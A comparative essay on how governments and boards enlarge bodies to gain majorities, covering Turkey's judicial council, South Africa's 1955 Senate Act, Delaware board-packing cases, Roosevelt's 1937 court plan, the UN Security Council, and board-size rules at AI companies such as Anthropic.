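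Enlarging the Court of Cassation and the Council of State in 2011 had not made them dependable for the government, since candidates reportedly close to it failed to win regular seats in the earlier rounds at both courts. But The Peninsula's *Govt-backed candidates win Turkish judicial vote* (2014) reported that government-backed candidates won eight of the ten seats in the main vote on 12 October. With the minister, the undersecretary and the president's four appointees, the government's side then held fourteen of the council's twenty-two seats.

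The government had needed only six of the ten elected seats to reach twelve, because the executive was guaranteed six. Those six were far from a majority, but they meant that the government's opponents had to win nearly all the other seats. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eyes on results of decisive vote at top Turkish judicial body* reported before the vote that the government might consider changing the constitution if it fell short of twelve. If this is accurate, by 2014 the government's support for an elected council depended on winning the elections.

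### From twenty-two members to thirteen

In July 2016 part of the military attempted a coup, for which the government blamed the Gülen movement. The authorities then dismissed about a third of the country's roughly 11,000 judges and prosecutors, by the Venice Commission's count. A second referendum, on 16 April 2017, approved a presidential system and cut the council from twenty-two members to thirteen.

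The cut from twenty-two members to thirteen helped the government more than the enlargement had. The president kept four appointments, and the minister and the undersecretary kept their seats, so the executive went from six of twenty-two members to six of thirteen, one short of a majority. Parliament would elect the other seven, four of whom had to come from the high courts. Judges, prosecutors and the high courts could no longer choose any members themselves.

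In 2017 the Venice Commission called this composition "extremely problematic". A president whose party held two-fifths of the seats in parliament could expect to win enough of the seven places for a majority on the council, and a party with three-fifths could fill all seven. The parties behind the amendments held more than three-fifths of the seats at the time, and the amendments required a new council within thirty days.

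The 2017 change doesn't show what the AKP intended in 2010, because the party had since lost an ally and survived a coup attempt. In comments to the Venice Commission in 2024, the Turkish authorities argued that Gülen's followers had appeared to run the judiciary since the first council election and that only dismissals could restore the rule of law. If they were right, the 2010 council is a weaker example of pluralism. But it would also mean that the list the government's own ministry circulated, which won every elected seat in that election, helped a faction take control.

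## South Africa's Senate, 1955: adding seats to reach a protected majority

In 1955 South Africa's government wanted to take Coloured voters in the Cape Province off the electoral roll they shared with white voters. ("Coloured" was the official term for people the state classed as neither white nor African, most of them of mixed descent.) This required the votes of two-thirds of all members of both houses of Parliament, sitting together, and the government was about eighteen votes short. Unlike Orbán's coalition in Hungary, which had a two-thirds majority before it added any seats, the South African government got its two-thirds by passing an ordinary law that restructured the Senate.

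### The protected vote

The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute, joined four colonies into the Union of South Africa. In the Cape, men who met property and literacy tests could vote whatever their race, while the Transvaal and the Orange River Colony let only white men vote. The Act kept each colony's rules. Under section 35, Parliament needed the votes of two-thirds of the total membership of both houses, in a joint sitting, to disqualify Cape voters because of their race. Section 152 required the same majority to change section 35 or section 152 itself, so a government couldn't repeal the protection by simple majority and then disqualify the voters.

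Natal's few non-white voters had no such protection. Hansard (1909) records an attempt in the House of Commons to extend the two-thirds rule to Africans in Natal. Colonel Seely replied for the government that only about 200 people there would benefit.

Section 24 of the Act, reprinted in *Responsible government in the Dominions*, fixed the Senate's composition only "for ten years after the establishment of the Union". After that, Parliament could change it by ordinary law, and it did so more than once. The *Senate Act, 1926* (1926) let a new prime minister replace the senators nominated by the government. In 1949 Parliament added four seats for South West Africa, now Namibia, and the governing party gained all four.

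*The South African Senate* (Beinart, 1957) describes the original Senate as partly a guardian of the constitution and a watchdog for the "coloured races" who lacked full representation in the lower house. But from 1920, the Senate itself was easier to change than the constitutional clause it protected.

The clause could also block a change only if more than a third of the members opposed it. In 1936 a joint sitting voted 169 to 11 to remove the Cape's African voters from the common roll (Umsebenzi, *Hertzog's Native Bill Passed*, 1936). Most of the opposition had agreed to the change, so nobody needed to enlarge either house.

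### The rulings of 1952

The National Party won the 1948 election on a platform of apartheid. Coloured voters could swing several Cape constituencies to its main rival, the United Party, so the government had an electoral motive as well as a racial one for moving them to a separate roll. In 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act, which did this and gave them four representatives of their own. The houses sat separately, and each passed the Act by a simple majority.

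The government argued that the two-thirds rule had lapsed. The Statute of Westminster had allowed Parliament since 1931 to amend British laws that applied in South Africa, including the South Africa Act. After the 1936 vote, the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, had ruled that courts could not question the procedure a sovereign Parliament used to pass a law.

Four voters challenged the 1951 act, and on 20 March 1952 five judges of the Appellate Division unanimously declared it invalid, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*. Overruling their own precedent, they reasoned that the Statute of Westminster gave its powers to "Parliament", which the South Africa Act defined as two houses voting separately on most subjects, but together and with a two-thirds majority on the Cape franchise. The case note *Minister of the Interior v Harris* describes this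 as a distinction between what Parliament may do by legislation and what its parts must do in order to legislate. Parliament was free to take the vote away, but a bill to do so was not an act of Parliament if the two houses had passed it separately by simple majorities.

Prime Minister D. F. Malan refused to accept the ruling. Within three months his government passed a law, again by simple majorities, that turned the members of Parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to reverse such rulings. The opposition boycotted the new court, and in August the remaining members reinstated the 1951 act. On 13 November the Appellate Division also struck down the law creating the High Court of Parliament. It held that a protected right implied access to a real court, and that the High Court of Parliament was Parliament under another name.

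The government won more seats in the 1953 election and then tried the route the court had described, a two-thirds vote at a joint sitting. That September it fell 16 votes short, according to *Cape Voting Bill*. Observers expected Malan to split the appeal court into divisions and appoint friendly judges to a division for constitutional cases. His successor, Johannes Strijdom, instead enlarged the court and the Senate.

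### The two laws of 1955

The Appellate Division Quorum Act required eleven judges to hear any case about the validity of an act of Parliament. Five judges had heard the 1952 case, and eleven was the smallest bench on which other judges could outvote them, by six to five. The government appointed five or six new judges, depending on the account.

The Senate Act raised the number of senators from 48 to 89 and changed how most of them reached office:

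- The government would nominate sixteen senators instead of eight.
- Each province would have one senator for every five members of its electoral college, with a minimum of eight. The college consisted of the province's members of the lower house, the House of Assembly, and its provincial councillors. This gave the Cape 22 senators and the Transvaal 27, and left Natal and the Orange Free State with eight each.
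- The colleges would elect senators by majority vote instead of proportional representation, so that whichever party controlled a college could choose all of that province's senators.

It was reasonable to give larger provinces more seats. Beinart points out that equal representation had been a great concession by the Cape in 1909. But the National Party controlled the electoral colleges of both provinces that gained seats, and giving larger provinces more seats did not require the change to majority voting.

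The Senate Act needed only ordinary majorities to pass. The Assembly voted 82 to 53 to let the government introduce the bill (*Upper House in Africa*), and the old Senate approved it 24 to 15 (Press, *Senate Bill Passed*, 1955). Thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria, all National Party supporters, signed a petition against the enlargement (South African History Online, *Separate representation voters amendment act commences*).

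The opposition also worried that the National Party would control the Senate for years even if it lost an election. According to *South African Senate Bill*, Eben Dönges, the minister of the interior, responded with an amendment that would let a bill become law without a joint sitting even if the Senate had rejected it. The enlarged Senate would thus have had less power over ordinary laws than the old one, but its members' votes still counted in full at joint sittings on the protected clauses.

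### Counting the joint sitting

In 1955 the National Party held 94 of the Assembly's 159 seats, the United Party 50 and smaller groups the other 15 (Horrell, 1955, *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1954–1955*). In the Senate the government had 26 supporters and the opposition 21, with one seat vacant. The government therefore held 120 of the 207 seats in the two houses combined, and a two-thirds majority required 138. Even with all seven members of the Conservative Party, founded by United Party rebels, it would have been eleven votes short.

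Counts of the government's seats in the old Senate vary. *Upper House in Africa* puts the number at 30, which would have left the government fourteen votes short of the required majority, while the vote of September 1953 implies about 28.

If the old senators had all stayed in office, the formula for a proportional threshold would have required (138 − 120) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 54 new seats, all filled by allies. The government managed with 41 because the Governor-General dissolved the old Senate in November 1955, and the government's opponents held twelve seats in the new one instead of twenty-one. In Kosař and Šipulová's terms, this was both expanding and swapping.

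The table separates the larger Senate from the new voting method. The middle rows are hypothetical.

| Senate | Government senators | Government votes in both houses | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 seats, proportional (the old Senate) | 26 | 120 | 138 of 207 | 18 short |
| 48 seats, majority voting | 36 | 130 | 138 of 207 | 8 short |
| 89 seats, proportional | about 61 | about 155 | 166 of 248 | about 11 short |
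| 89 seats, majority voting (the new Senate) | 77 | 171 | 166 of 248 | 5 over |

In the second row, the government has its eight nominees, the four senators for South West Africa and all eight from each of the three provinces it controlled. In the third row, it is assumed to win 63 per cent of the provincial seats, as it did under proportional representation in 1960. To reach 166 under that system, it would have needed 52 of the 65 provincial seats, or 80 per cent. So neither change would have been enough on its own, because the government needed both the extra seats and majority voting to fill nearly all of them.

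The Senate Act ended the opposition's power to keep a bill below two-thirds. Before the Act, this took 70 members, and the government's opponents had 86. Afterwards it took 83, and they had 77.

The new Parliament met in joint sitting in February 1956 to consider the South Africa Act Amendment Act, which revalidated the 1951 law and removed the Cape franchise from the protected clauses. Press' *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956) reported that an opposition amendment lost by 170 votes to 65. The government therefore had four votes more than it needed. The Labour leader, Alexander Hepple, walked out after calling the sitting "a packed Parliament and a fraud".

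### Why ten judges upheld the scheme

The United Party sued in the names of two Coloured voters, asking the court to invalidate both the Senate Act and the 1956 act and to stop the minister from taking the two men off the common roll. A full bench of the Supreme Court in Cape Town unanimously refused in May 1956. In November the Appellate Division dismissed the appeal by ten votes to one, according to Horrell's *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1955–1956*. The law reports published the decision in 1957 as *Collins v Minister of the Interior*.

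The voters argued that the guarantee in the South Africa Act would be worthless unless it implied some limit on Parliament's power to reconstitute the Senate. The majority's reasoning against this can be set out in steps:

1. The South Africa Act gave Parliament the power to change the Senate's composition by ordinary law.
2. The Senate Act used that power. It had no direct effect on anybody's right to vote, so the two-thirds rule did not apply to it.
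3. The 1956 act did affect the right to vote, but two-thirds of both houses had passed it in a joint sitting, as section 152 required.
4. Each act, taken by itself, was within Parliament's powers.
5. Two valid acts do not become invalid because the government planned them together, so its purpose made no legal difference.

Horrell reports that the Chief Justice acknowledged the Senate Act had "no doubt" supplied the government with its two-thirds majority. But a further step was still needed to destroy the voters' rights, and Parliament had taken that step in the prescribed way.

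The text of the South Africa Act supports the first premise. Its drafters protected the Senate's composition for only ten years, so a court could hardly treat the lack of later protection as an oversight. Parliament had also altered the Senate before, so a judge who wanted to read a limit into the Act would have had to explain why adding four seats in 1949 was acceptable but adding forty-one in 1955 was not.

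The last premise, that a court must look at each law separately, is the most open to attack, because it lets a government divide any forbidden act into two permitted ones. On the majority's reading, any government willing to rebuild the Senate first could get around the two-thirds rule.

Enlarging the bench probably did not change the outcome. At least four of the ten judges in the majority had been on the court before the new appointments, so without the new judges the government would still have won by at least four votes to one. The Cape Town judges, whose bench the Quorum Act did not change, had reached the same result. In 1955 the government could not have known that it would win without the new judges, because it had lost twice without winning a single appeal judge's vote.

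### Schreiner's dissent

Oliver Schreiner, who had also sat in the March 1952 case, was the only dissenter. He said nobody seriously disputed that the Senate Act was part of a plan to provide the two-thirds majority, or that Parliament had enacted it solely for that purpose. Section 152 required the agreement of both "Houses of Parliament". As Horrell summarises the judgment, Schreiner held that a Senate was not a House of Parliament in this sense if the government had constituted it specially, "by nomination or its equivalent", to secure a two-thirds majority in a planned joint sitting. On that reading, no valid joint sitting had taken place and the 1956 act was invalid.

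The phrase about nomination fits how most senators were chosen. The government nominated sixteen directly, and majority voting let its party choose another fifty-seven in three provinces without regard to the minority there.

Schreiner's method was close to that of the 1952 ruling, in which the court asked what "Parliament" meant when the Cape franchise was at stake and found that a vote by each house was not enough. Schreiner asked the same question about "House". His reading was narrower than the limit the voters had proposed, since it need not have affected the Senate's power to pass ordinary laws.

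Schreiner's test is weak because it depends on the government's purpose, which was obvious in 1955. The purpose would have been much harder to show if the government had enlarged the Senate years before it needed the votes, or had kept proportional representation and made a plausible argument about population. The test would have stopped the 1955 scheme and protected the voters in this case, but it might not have stopped less open schemes.

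### Protected threshold, unprotected composition

Changing the threshold in the South Africa Act took two-thirds of both houses together, but an ordinary law could change the composition of the body that had to meet that threshold. A government with simple majorities in both houses, and enough control over who became a senator, could therefore reach two-thirds without persuading any opponents or amending the entrenched rule.

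The voters' protection was thus only as strong as the weaker of the two rules. If section 152 had also covered the Senate's composition, the Senate Act would have needed 138 votes in a joint sitting of the old Parliament, and the government had about 120. The same weakness can arise wherever m of n members must agree but an easier procedure decides who the members are, whether they are legislators or keyholders.

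The threshold was proportional, so enlarging the Senate raised the number of votes needed from 138 to 166, but the government created enough seats to cover the difference.

### A majority for a single vote

Strijdom's government needed its two-thirds majority only once, whereas a government that packs a court needs its majority to last because new cases keep arriving. The 1956 act removed the Cape franchise from sections 35 and 152, so later governments could legislate on Coloured voters by simple majority. Beinart judged that the Senate Act and the 1956 act together had removed virtually all the rigidity in the constitution. The equal status of English and Afrikaans remained entrenched, though the same two steps could have removed that protection.

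The enlarged Senate had little else to do. Africa South's *The Senate Farce*, a hostile account, described a senator whose only contribution to a session was a speech of about 600 words, and put his pay at £3 a word. In 1960, when the government no longer needed the larger majority, Parliament cut the Senate to 54 members and restored proportional representation.

Coloured voters did not regain their place on the common roll. *Mixed Voting for Last Time* (Press, 1956) reported that a provincial by-election in Uitenhage would be the last at which they voted alongside white people in the Cape. They first elected their separate representatives in 1958. In 1968 Parliament passed a law to abolish those seats too, for which it no longer needed a two-thirds majority.

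## Company boards in Delaware: when sitting directors add the seats

Courts in Delaware, the state where many US companies are incorporated, examine why directors add seats to their own board, whereas South Africa's appeal judges refused to examine why Parliament had enlarged the Senate. In 1988 and 2003, Delaware courts ruled against enlargements that the companies' own rules allowed.

### Who sets the size of a board

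Shareholders elect a company's directors, normally at the annual meeting required by the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*. A company's charter is its founding document, and its bylaws are the more detailed rules beneath it. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the bylaws set the number of directors or a way to fix it, such as a board resolution, unless the charter sets the number. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 109. Bylaws* (2023), shareholders can amend the bylaws, and the charter can give the directors the same power. Changing the charter is harder because it normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders.

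Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the sitting directors may also fill any new seats. A board can therefore create seats and fill them at a single meeting. Directors can add seats to protect themselves, whereas in the political cases a government added seats to outvote the incumbents.

Sitting directors can also cut seats. In 2016 a Delaware court stopped an eight-member board from cutting the seats up for election from three to one just before a contested vote. *Delaware Court Enjoins “Board Reduction Plan” Aimed at Undermining Threatened Proxy Contest* (2016) quotes "Stockholders elect directors, not the other way around" as the principle behind such rulings.

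### Two seats at Atlas

The leading case is *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation* (Allen, 1988). Atlas was a mining company that had sold other businesses to concentrate on gold. Its largest shareholder, Blasius, owned 9.1 per cent and wanted Atlas to borrow heavily, sell assets and pay its shareholders $35 million in cash and $125 million in bonds. Atlas's management disliked the plan.

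Blasius could not easily remove Atlas's seven directors. Their terms were staggered, so only some of them faced election each year, and shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause unless the charter allows more. But Atlas's charter permitted up to fifteen directors. On 30 December 1987 Blasius began asking shareholders for written consents, which count like votes at a meeting, to raise the number to fifteen and elect eight people of its choice. A group with no allies on a seven-member board needs eight new seats for a majority, which was exactly the number the charter allowed.

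The board held an emergency meeting by telephone the next day. It raised the number of directors from seven to nine and appointed Harry Winters, an expert in mining economics, and John Devaney, the company's chief financial officer. The table shows how this affected Blasius's plan.

| Directors added by the board | Sitting directors | Seats left under the limit of fifteen | Most that Blasius could fill |
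|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 8 of 15, a majority |
| One | 8 | 7 | 7 of 15 |
| Two, as happened | 9 | 6 | 6 of 15 |

One extra director would have been enough to keep the incumbents' majority. Atlas's chief executive testified that he and the company's lawyer had discussed adding none, one, two or eight. The second new director gave the incumbents a margin in case one of them left.

The board could block Blasius by adding only two directors because the charter limited its size. Without that limit, Blasius could have responded by asking shareholders for ten new seats instead of eight. A cap on a body's size stops the two sides from adding seats endlessly, but it favours whoever fills the spare seats first. Blasius later asked shareholders to remove the two new directors, but the court never had to decide whether shareholders could do so without cause.

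### Why good faith was not enough

The directors argued that they were carrying out an older plan to strengthen the board. The chief executive had sounded out Winters about joining in 1986, but he did nothing more until Blasius presented its proposal in December 1987. The board was already due to consider Winters at a meeting on 6 January, but nobody had proposed Devaney. The directors hurried because their lawyer feared a court might forbid them to add members. They admitted that Blasius could not have collected its consents by 6 January.

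Chancellor William Allen, who heard the case, concluded that the board had acted in good faith but mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority. The directors reasonably feared that the plan would badly damage Atlas, and a week later the investment bank Goldman Sachs told them that the plan could bankrupt the company. Allen also doubted the plan and thought the two appointees were sensible choices.

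Directors who act carefully, honestly and without a conflict of interest usually win at this point, because courts defer to their business judgement. Allen gave three connected reasons for not deferring here:

1. Directors control property that they do not own, and the shareholders' vote is what makes their power legitimate.
2. Courts defer to directors on how to run the business. Adding seats to defeat a vote is a decision about how much power shareholders and directors each have.
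3. Directors are the shareholders' agents, and an agent cannot have the last word on his authority over the people he acts for, however honest he is.

Blasius wanted a rule that any board action taken mainly to thwart a vote is automatically invalid. Allen thought this too broad. He imagined a bidder pressing shareholders to sell cheaply so that it could take 51 per cent of a company, and considered it a close question whether the board could issue new shares to dilute the bidder's stake. He therefore held that directors who act mainly to thwart a vote must show a "compelling justification".

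Atlas's directors had no compelling justification for adding the seats. A shareholder with 9 per cent of the stock was asking the other shareholders for their support, and the board had the time and money to argue against it. The directors' only remaining argument was that they knew better than the shareholders, which Allen held to be irrelevant to who should sit on the board. He set aside the enlargement and both appointments.

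Blasius was also trying to outvote incumbents by adding seats, and it proposed eight, while the board had added two. The court did not object to Blasius's plan, because the shareholders themselves would have been adding the seats. It set aside the board's enlargement so that the shareholders could still vote for their own.

Blasius's eight candidates still lost, with consents from about 1,442,000 shares when they needed about 1,486,000. Brokers often submitted several cards for different clients, and the officials who counted them treated later revocations as cancelling more than 56,000 consents. If they had counted those consents, all of Blasius's proposals would have narrowly passed. Allen upheld the count, so the incumbents kept control without the two extra seats.

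### Two of five or two of seven

In *Blasius*, the extra seats determined whether shareholders could elect a majority of the board, whereas the challengers in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.* (Holland, 2003) were going to be a minority whether or not the board was enlarged.

Liquid Audio sold software for distributing music over the internet. MM Companies, part of a group with about 7 per cent of the shares, had twice offered to buy the company. In 2002 MM nominated candidates for the two seats up for election on the five-member board. It also proposed adding four more seats and filling them with its own people. By mid-August it was clear that MM's two nominees would win the existing seats. On 22 August, five weeks before the meeting, the board increased its size from five to seven and appointed two directors.

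Shareholders elected MM's two candidates and rejected the four extra seats. The trial judge upheld the board's enlargement because the shareholders had the same choices after it as before. But he also found that the directors had enlarged the board because they feared that one or two of their colleagues would resign rather than work with MM's nominees.

| Incumbents who resign | Five-member board: incumbents to MM | Seven-member board: incumbents to MM |
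|---|---|---|
| None | 3–2 | 5–2 |
| One | 2–2 | 4–2 |
| Two | 1–2 | 3–2 |

The remaining directors fill vacancies under the Delaware Code's default rule, so two resignations from a board of five could have let MM's nominees choose the replacements.

The enlargement also weakened MM's nominees if nobody resigned. To win a vote they needed to persuade two colleagues instead of one, and their share of the votes fell from 40 per cent on a board of five to 29 per cent on a board of seven. After the meeting, four of the seven directors had been chosen by fellow directors and never elected by shareholders. Without the new seats, this would have been true of two of the five.

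The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's decision in January 2003. Justice Randy Holland wrote that an enlargement could be unlawful even if the challengers still won seats and were not seeking outright control. This one was unlawful because the directors had acted mainly to make the shareholders' vote less effective in a contested election and had shown no compelling justification. Holland quoted a rule from 1971 that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The directors had valid powers to enlarge the board and fill the seats, but they had timed their use for an improper purpose.

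The directors had a better argument than Atlas's directors did. Shareholders later declined to give MM control, and the two new seats guarded against MM gaining it by accident. But the directors added the seats before anyone had voted, when they could have asked shareholders to approve them at the September meeting.

### The test since 2023

The "compelling justification" test proved hard to use, as Chief Justice Collins Seitz explained in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (Seitz, 2023). Once a court demanded such a justification, the directors nearly always lost. Judges who thought a board had behaved reasonably therefore avoided the test by defining its terms narrowly. Seitz merged it with the general test for defences against takeovers. When directors interfere with a board election, or with a vote in a contest for control, they must now prove two things:

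- They faced a real threat to an important interest of the company, and their motives were not selfish or disloyal. A belief that they know what is best for shareholders does not count as a threat.
- Their response was reasonable and went no further than necessary. It must not deprive shareholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

The case concerned new shares rather than new board seats. Two people each owned half of UIP, a property services company, and could not agree on directors. One of them, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint a custodian with broad powers over the company. The board then sold a one-third stake to a long-serving employee, which cut Coster's share from half to a third and ended the deadlock.

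The board won. Appointing the custodian could have let investors cancel contracts on which UIP depended, and the company had long promised the employee a stake. Coster could also still win a vote by siding with either of the other two owners.

Atlas's directors would probably lose under this test too, since they stopped shareholders from electing a new majority even though they had time to argue their case. Liquid Audio is harder to decide because two seats was the smallest addition that would have preserved the incumbents' majority after two resignations. The directors could therefore claim they did no more than necessary, and the outcome might depend on whether the resignations they feared were a real threat.

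### What a court needs in order to review purpose

*Coster v. UIP* (2024), a law review comment on the case, quotes the principle that directors' actions are "twice-tested", first for legal authority and then for fairness. Delaware's judges can apply the second test partly because they can question the people who added the seats. Atlas's chief executive had to testify, and the court read his diary, in which he had written two months earlier that "we must dilute these people down". A court reviewing a statute can rarely question the legislators.

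The judges also did not sit on the boards whose enlargement they reviewed. Venezuela's enlarged tribunal heard the challenge to its own enlargement and took three years to dismiss it. The Atlas ruling came within seven months and the Liquid Audio ruling within five. Both rulings undid the appointments, unlike the Turkish ruling on the law of February 2014.

Allen's reasoning would not transfer easily to most of the political cases. It restrains agents who enlarge their own body to escape control by the people they answer to. Chávez's and Orbán's coalitions enlarged other bodies, and could claim to act for the voters who had elected them. The South African case is closer, because Parliament rebuilt one of its own houses to get around a limit on its power.

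A test of purpose is also easier to satisfy if directors enlarge the board early. Seitz remarked that the Atlas case would have been different if the board had added the seats "on a clear day", before Blasius began its campaign. Directors who expect a challenge can appoint allies before anyone announces one, and a court would struggle to establish their purpose. Schreiner's test in South Africa had the same weakness. A fixed number in the charter would have worked better in both Delaware cases, because neither the directors nor the shareholders could normally have changed it alone.

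### Board seats at AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors. Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the Trust's detailed terms were unpublished and that shareholders could apparently overrule or change it. In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering (Anthropic, 2026). The public version of such a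 filing normally includes the charter and bylaws, which would contain any rule on the number of directors. In an October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation gained the right to appoint OpenAI's directors, which is separate from the right to change how many there are.

Delaware's default rules protect directors elected by a special class of shares better against removal than against being outvoted. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can remove such a director without cause. But unless the charter fixes the size of the board, the number of seats depends on the bylaws, which shareholders can amend. A trust that elects three of five directors would lose its majority if the company added two seats that others filled. The charter could prevent this by fixing the number of seats, requiring the trust's consent to any change, or entitling the trust to a share of the seats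 rather than a set number.

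## What the cases share, and two that went differently

In most of the cases so far, people who wanted new votes found it easier to create seats than to dismiss sitting members. The table compares these enlargements with two cases that went differently: President Roosevelt's failed plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court and the enlargement of the UN Security Council. It counts appointees as allies of whoever chose them, although some, such as István Stumpf in Hungary, often did not vote as allies.

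| Body and year | Seats | Who could add seats | Who filled them | What removing a member took | Time to a new majority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1937 | 9, up to 15 proposed | Congress, by ordinary law | Nobody | Impeachment, two-thirds of the Senate | None, as the bill failed | Roosevelt filled seven of the nine seats by the end of 1941 |
| South Africa, Senate, 1955 | 48 to 89 | Parliament, by ordinary law | The government and provincial colleges, most of which its party controlled | Dissolving the whole Senate | Under a year, to reach two-thirds | Coloured voters lost their place on the common roll |
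| UN Security Council, 1965 | 11 to 15 | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | The General Assembly | For a permanent member, a change it could veto | Elected members could reach the threshold alone from 1966 | Vetoes survived |
| Atlas, 1987, and Liquid Audio, 2002 | 7 to 9 and 5 to 7 | The boards themselves | The boards themselves | A shareholder vote, for cause | None, as incumbents already had one | Courts undid both enlargements |
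| Argentina, Supreme Court, 1990 | 5 to 9 | Congress, by ordinary law | The president and Senate | Impeachment, two-thirds of each house | Immediate | A reliable majority for the president |
| Venezuela, Supreme Tribunal, 2004 | 20 to 32 | The assembly, by a disputed simple majority | The assembly, by simple majority | Two-thirds of the assembly, until the same law added easier routes | Seven months | Few rulings against the government in sensitive cases |
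| Turkey, judicial council, 2010 | 7 to 22 | Three-fifths of parliament and a referendum | Mostly judges and prosecutors, by election | Constitutional amendment | Five weeks | The alliance with the government broke in 2013 |
| Turkey, Constitutional Court, 2010 | 11 to 17 | Three-fifths of parliament and a referendum | The president and parliament | Constitutional amendment or a decision of the court | Gradual | A conservative shift, but some major rulings against the government |
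| Hungary, Constitutional Court, 2011 | 11 to 15 | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament | Constitutional amendment, two-thirds of parliament | Nineteen months | The government won 10 of 13 selected cases, after losing 10 of 10 |
| Hungary, Monetary Council, 2013 | 7 to 9 | Parliament, by a new act | The government's side | Legal grounds such as serious misconduct | None, as its appointees already had one | Interest rate cuts continued |

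### Harder to remove than to outvote

Venezuela's constitution required a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly to remove a justice, but Chávez's coalition enlarged the tribunal with a simple majority. In Argentina and the United States, too, an ordinary law can add seats to the supreme court, while removing a justice takes an impeachment and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A party with 55 of the US Senate's 100 seats is twelve votes short of convicting a justice. A bill adding seats needs a simple majority there, or sixty votes if opponents filibuster, and a simple majority can abolish the filibuster.

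The gap made no difference to Hungary's Constitutional Court, because Orbán's coalition had two-thirds of parliament and could amend the constitution either to add judges or to remove them. It added judges, while Tisza, which had the same choice in 2026, removed five. Turkey's governing party could also do either by constitutional amendment, with voters' approval. It enlarged the judicial council this way in 2010 and replaced the council's members the same way in 2017.

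In South Africa the government could have the whole Senate dissolved, so removing senators was no obstacle either. The important difference there was that the Senate was easier to change than the franchise.

Venezuela's 2004 law also made it easier to remove members, so the coalition narrowed the gap between the difficulty of adding members and the difficulty of removing them. A two-thirds rule on removal gives members little protection if an ordinary law can create another way to force them out.

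Hungary's central bank is a mixed case. Parliament could add council seats by passing an act, but EU law allows a central bank governor to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the job. The government waited for the governor's term to end.

### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

In February 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint one extra justice for every sitting justice who had served at least ten years and had not retired at seventy. Six of the nine justices were over seventy. Roosevelt would have gained an appointment for each of them, to a new seat if the justice stayed or to the vacant one if he retired.

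The Court had struck down several of Roosevelt's main economic laws. Three justices usually voted to uphold them, so by the seat formula he needed four new allies for a majority. Six would have given him nine of fifteen votes.

Roosevelt's party held about three-quarters of the Senate, and the bill needed only ordinary majorities, but it failed because too many Democrats refused to support it. In March, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes discredited the official justification, that elderly justices had fallen behind with their work. He explained in a letter to a Democratic senator that the Court was up to date and that extra justices would slow it down, because more people would have to hear, discuss and decide each case.

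The bill then began to look unnecessary. Between March and May the Court upheld a state minimum wage law, the National Labor Relations Act and the Social Security Act. On 18 May Willis Van Devanter, one of the most conservative justices, announced his retirement, and the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill the same day. Joseph Robinson, the majority leader, was still gathering votes for a compromise when he died on 14 July. Eight days later the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

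The defeat was less certain than that lopsided final vote suggests. Kosař and Šipulová describe the outcome as in doubt to the end, even though public support was fading. They also treat Justice Owen Roberts's change of position that spring as a typical example of political pressure on judges, but historians still argue about its cause. Roberts had cast his vote in the minimum-wage case at a private conference in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, though he may still have been reacting to Roosevelt's landslide the month before.

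The defeat left Congress's power over the size of the Court intact. Congress had set the number at nine in 1869. In 1954 the Senate approved an amendment to fix the number permanently, but it never passed the House. An amendment needs such large majorities that both parties have to support it at the same time, and a party that expects to control Congress and the presidency before long has a reason to keep the power to change the Court's size.

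Daly (2022) notes in *“Good” Court-Packing?* that some lawyers dispute whether Congress may pack the Court by statute, but proponents generally assume that it can. Since 1937, the main protection has been a convention against court-packing. The convention has held so far, but any majority willing to accept the political consequences can end it.

### The Security Council's four extra seats

The UN Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council eleven members. Five were permanent (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elected the other six for two-year terms. A decision needed seven votes. Any permanent member could veto a decision by voting against it, except on procedural matters, but by long practice an abstention did not count as a veto.

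By 1963 the UN had more than twice as many members as in 1945, largely because former colonies had joined. That December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to add four elected seats to the Security Council and raise the number of votes needed for a decision to nine. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. A Charter amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, have ratified it, so any permanent member could have blocked this one. All five ratified it, and it came into force on 31 August 1965. They probably saw little to gain from offending dozens of new states over a change that did not affect their vetoes.

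Their vetoes survived, but the elected members gained a power that they had not had before.

| | Seven votes of eleven | Nine votes of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold as a share of seats | 64% | 60% |
| Elected members | 6, one short of the threshold | 10, one more than the threshold |
| Votes needed to block without a veto | 5 | 7 |
| Five permanent members opposed on procedure | They can block | They cannot block |

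Before the enlargement, every decision needed a vote in favour from at least one permanent member. Afterwards the ten elected members could supply all nine votes needed, provided that no permanent member used its veto. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference with the votes of its ten elected members alone, while four permanent members abstained and China took no part.

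The choice of nine votes as the threshold mattered. Ten would have kept the required share of members roughly the same, and eleven would have preserved the need for at least one permanent member's support. If the Charter had kept the threshold at seven, a minority of the fifteen members could have acted in the Council's name.

Adding seats doesn't weaken a veto held by a named member, because that member doesn't need a majority to block a decision. Under the UN Charter, each permanent member can also block changes to the permanent seats or to the Security Council's size by refusing to ratify them.

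### Two ways to judge an enlargement

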